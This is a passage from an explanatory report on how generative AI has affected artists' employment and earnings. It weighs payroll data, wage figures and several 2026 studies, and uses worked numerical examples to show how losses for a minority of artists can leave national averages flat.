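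In a third source, Gallup's workforce panel, about one in four artists reported using AI frequently, compared with one in five workers overall. Artists used it mostly to generate ideas, draft, learn and automate small tasks. Frequent users reported higher job satisfaction and more burnout, but much of this pattern disappeared when Makridis followed the same people over time. People in demanding jobs may simply be more likely to use AI. In the W. P. Carey School of Business's *Post-ChatGPT* (2026), Makridis said that adoption was associated with slightly higher earnings, "but the standard errors were high".

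The panel can provide little evidence about displacement, because artists can lose work when their clients use AI, whether or not the artists use it themselves.

Makridis concludes that AI has so far changed artists' tasks more than their pay. He warns that this does not rule out displacement, which might appear first in hiring, contracts and bargaining.

### Losses the comparison could miss

The exposure index concentrates on software that produces text and code. An occupation could have a low score because language models can't do its work, even if its workers lose commissions to image or music generators. Their losses would then count in the less exposed group and make the more exposed occupations look better by comparison. The index partly accounts for these generators, since *GPTs are GPTs* also considers software that combines language models with other generators.

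A result near zero is also weaker evidence when the margin of error is wide. If *b* were +0.02 with a standard error of 0.05 (invented figures), the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.08 to +0.12. For composers relative to dancers, that is a range from a 5% loss to an 8% gain, which would rule out a collapse but not a 4% loss.

The payroll results are especially slow to show changes in employment because they combine several rounds of employers' replies. Only the last of the six rounds behind the May 2023 estimates came after ChatGPT's release, compared with half of the rounds behind the May 2024 estimates. A firm that replied in 2021 and dismissed its illustrators in early 2023 could therefore still appear to employ them. This makes the weak employment growth in 2023 hard to attribute to ChatGPT, but any real effect would also have appeared late.

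ChatGPT was available for only the last month of 2022, so most of that year's increase in hours worked must have another cause. Recovery from the pandemic is one possibility.

The pandemic also makes the occupations harder to compare. Dancers and actors, who have the lowest scores, depend heavily on live or in-person work. As theatres and film sets recovered, employment in those occupations could have grown quickly, making growth among composers or art directors look weak by comparison. The 2023 actors' strike would have had the opposite effect.

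A trade's average earnings also exclude people who have left it. If five illustrators earn $60,000 and five earn $20,000, the average is $40,000. If two of the lower-paid illustrators then give up, the average rises to $45,000, although the group's total income from illustration has fallen by 10%.

Broad occupational categories can also hide losses. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts painters, sculptors and illustrators together as fine artists. If publishers stopped commissioning book covers while galleries sold more sculpture, the category's average income might not change.

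### American counts and wages up to 2025

Newer payroll figures are less reassuring than Makridis's results, particularly for graphic designers and animators. The 2025 figures in the table below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The 2024 figures for graphic designers and film editors come from Adobe, and the other 2024 figures come from Salary-by-occupation cheat-sheet's *Arts, design, entertainment, sports, and media occupations*, which reproduces the Bureau's data.

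| Payroll jobs | May 2024 | May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic designers | 214,260 | 197,830 | −7.7% |
| Film and video editors | 28,860 | 25,610 | −11.3% |
| Musicians and singers | 38,350 | 36,180 | −5.7% |
| Photographers | 51,230 | 51,760 | +1.0% |
| Actors | 38,800 | 55,000 | +41.8% |
| Merchandise displayers and window trimmers | 192,480 | 165,220 | −14.2% |

The loss of 16,430 graphic design jobs in one year is too large to be sampling error alone. An earlier Bureau of Labor Statistics estimate, of 212,720 designers in May 2023, had a relative standard error of 0.7%. The loss is also almost three times the growth of 5,600 jobs that the Bureau projected for the decade to 2034, although that projection includes the self-employed.

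AI is a plausible cause, but the table gives reasons for doubt. Merchandise displayers, who arrange shop windows and displays, lost a larger share of their jobs than graphic designers did, even though image generators can't do that work. Weak retail spending or a change in how firms classify their staff could have affected both occupations. The number of payroll jobs for photographers barely changed, although their stock pictures compete directly with AI images. The 42% jump in the number of actors shows how unstable one-year figures can be.

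Designers who lost salaried jobs may also have become freelancers, whom the payroll survey doesn't count.

Film editing may be a case of average pay rising in a shrinking trade. The median wage rose 6.3%, to $75,420, while more than a tenth of the jobs disappeared. Adobe suggests that the lower-paid jobs were lost first. Graphic designers' median wage rose 2.7%, to $62,960, which was roughly flat after inflation.

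Special effects artists and animators had the largest decline in payroll jobs between May 2022 and May 2025, from 35,990 to 19,970, or 45%. The 2022 estimate was imprecise, but even if the true number was 29,300, the bottom of its plausible range, jobs fell by about a third. Median pay rose only 3% over the three years, to $102,030, while consumer prices rose about 10%. Studios were ordering fewer series in the same period, so the figures can't show how many of these jobs AI eliminated.

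Fine artists on payrolls numbered 11,220 in May 2025, and their median wage, adjusted for inflation, was 12.1% lower than in 2015. The median had peaked around 2021, before the new image generators appeared. Photographers on payrolls earned a median of $42,520 a year in May 2024.

Data USA's *Artists & related workers*, which uses household data, reports 181,934 people in this broader group in 2024, up from 109,353 in 2014. The site gives average annual growth as 66.4%, but its own figures show that this is the total for ten years, or about 5% a year. Much of that growth could have come before generative AI, so it is weak evidence that artists have done well since.

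Adobe's *The Future of Creative Work* reports that American job postings for creative professionals rose by 8% between September 2025 and April 2026. The increase could be a recovery, but employers may also advertise more in spring than in autumn, and not every posting leads to a hire.

Otis College's *Report on the Creative Economy* (2026) concludes that AI is not responsible for recent job losses in California's creative economy. The earlier slump in film and television production supports that conclusion for some of the losses, but does not rule out a smaller effect from AI. *The Art in Artificial Intelligence* (Laghaei and Vu, 2026) examines how exposed Canada's creative occupations are to AI, and identifies opportunities for higher productivity and significant risks to employment and pay. Like the American index, these exposure scores estimate what AI could do and do not measure how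 many artists have lost work.

### Creative industries and the demand for AI skills

*AI Skill Demand and Employment Stratification in Copyright-Intensive Information Industries* (2026), by U.S. Copyright Office economists Palmedo, Lutes and Safner, shows a clearer decline than Makridis found. It uses payroll records for film and sound recording, publishing, and broadcasting, where employment fell by 6.0% on average between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024. Employment in all other industries rose by 3.9% over the same period.

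The difference-in-differences estimate is a loss of 1,432 workers per industry in each state, statistically significant at the 1% level. The test for different trends before 2023 gave *p* = 0.089, which is above the usual 5% threshold but low enough to leave some doubt about whether the industries would have followed parallel trends without AI.

Strikes and the fall in television production are alternative explanations. Palmedo and colleagues dropped New York and California from the data for the second and third quarters of 2023, when writers and actors were on strike, and got similar results. But the actors' strike lasted into November, and orders for new series kept falling after it ended, so this check only partly rules out these explanations.

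The study also measures whole industries rather than artists, so it counts a film studio's accountants as well as its animators, and its publishing category includes software companies. It omits design firms, performing arts companies and independent artists because the industry categories combine them with unrelated businesses, such as law firms and sports teams. The 6.0% fall therefore doesn't show what share of artists lost their jobs.

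The paper is mainly about the demand for AI skills. Palmedo and colleagues counted job advertisements that required these skills in each metropolitan area's information sector and compared the counts with employment in the three industries. The table shows the estimated difference in jobs for each group of workers when the number of AI advertisements rises from two to three.

| Workers | 2018–2022 | 2023–2024 |
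|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree or higher | +3.6 | +3.3 |
| High school diploma only | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Men | +1.3 | +1.1 |
| Women | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Aged 22–24 | −3.7 | −4.6 |
| Aged 25–34 | +2.9 | +2.5 |
| Aged 55–64 | −1.7 | −1.2 |

Higher demand for AI skills was associated with more jobs for graduates and people aged 25–34, but fewer for the youngest workers. The result for the youngest workers is consistent with the concern that entry-level creative jobs are disappearing, but the same pattern appeared before 2023. The later estimate for this group is more negative, though the confidence intervals overlap.

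Palmedo and colleagues describe the relationship as more polarised after 2022. Their combined figures give limited support for this, because the gaps between graduates and people with only a high school diploma, and between men and women, narrowed. The figures are also correlations across places and periods. Employers in a city with a growing software company might advertise more AI jobs and hire more graduates without one causing the other.

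*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, reports a more optimistic result for occupations in general. It rates how applicable AI is to each occupation using scores that other researchers derived from 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant. Between 2019 and 2024, employment rose by 4% in 38 occupations where AI was most applicable and fell by about 1% in 35 where it was least applicable.

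Most of that period came before ChatGPT, however, and the direction changed between 2023 and 2024, when employment fell by about 0.5% in the most applicable group and rose by 2.4% in the least applicable. One year is too short to establish a trend, but it is more relevant to generative AI than the recovery from the pandemic.

The creative occupations in the paper mostly involve words. Jobs for writers and authors rose by 4% over the five years, while those for editors fell by 1%, for journalists by 6%, for translators by 9% and for proofreaders by 33%. Writers' average wages rose by 16%, but consumer prices rose by about 23%, so their real wages fell by around 5%. Broady and colleagues do not claim that AI caused any of these changes, and they do not list painters, graphic designers or musicians.

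### How platform losses can leave a national average flat

Image freelancers lost income on Upwork, and illustrators posted less on Pixiv, as Kim and colleagues found. Both results are consistent with Makridis's estimates that earnings were flat, because a national average can stay flat even when a minority of artists has serious losses.

If 1,000 illustrators each earn $45,000 a year and 100 of them lose a third of their income to AI, the average falls by only 3.3%, to $43,500. If the other 900 also earn 4% more that year, the average does not fall at all.

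| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 900 illustrators who keep their clients | $45,000 | $46,800 |
| 100 illustrators who lose work to AI | $45,000 | $30,000 |
| Average of all 1,000 | $45,000 | $45,120 |
| Median | $45,000 | $46,800 |

A comparison with occupations less exposed to AI could in principle reveal the loss. If earnings in those occupations also rose by 4%, illustrators would have averaged $46,800 without AI, so AI reduced their average by 3.6%. But a study with a margin of error of plus or minus five percentage points couldn't distinguish that from zero. The example is plausible, since 12% of the artists in the larger Japanese survey reported losing income to AI, although most of them lost less than half of their income.

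National statistics may also leave out people who lost work, because payroll surveys miss freelancers and household surveys usually miss second jobs. Many freelancers on international platforms live outside the United States, so American statistics on artists do not change when a designer in Bangladesh loses an American client.

The losses on Upwork were also small compared with a full income. The 5.2% fall in earnings that Hui and colleagues found there cost the average freelancer only about $125 a year. That is 0.3% of a total income of $45,000, far too little for a national survey to detect. A 5.2% fall would matter much more to someone who earned their whole living on Upwork.

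Staff jobs also change more slowly than freelance work. Brookings points out that employment contracts are rigid and that most jobs combine many tasks, such as meeting clients and managing colleagues, and AI can do only some of them. A company can stop buying logos from freelancers in a week but keep its staff designer for years. If it doesn't replace her when she leaves, the lost job appears in national figures long after the freelancers lost their work.

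If half of the 1,000 illustrators had lost a third of their income, the average would have fallen by nearly 17%, not counting any pay rises. A loss of that size across the more exposed occupations should have been visible in Makridis's data, unless many of the people affected had already left the trade. His results are evidence against a general collapse in artists' earnings by 2024, but they are compatible with large losses for some artists and with the fall in design jobs that appeared the following year.
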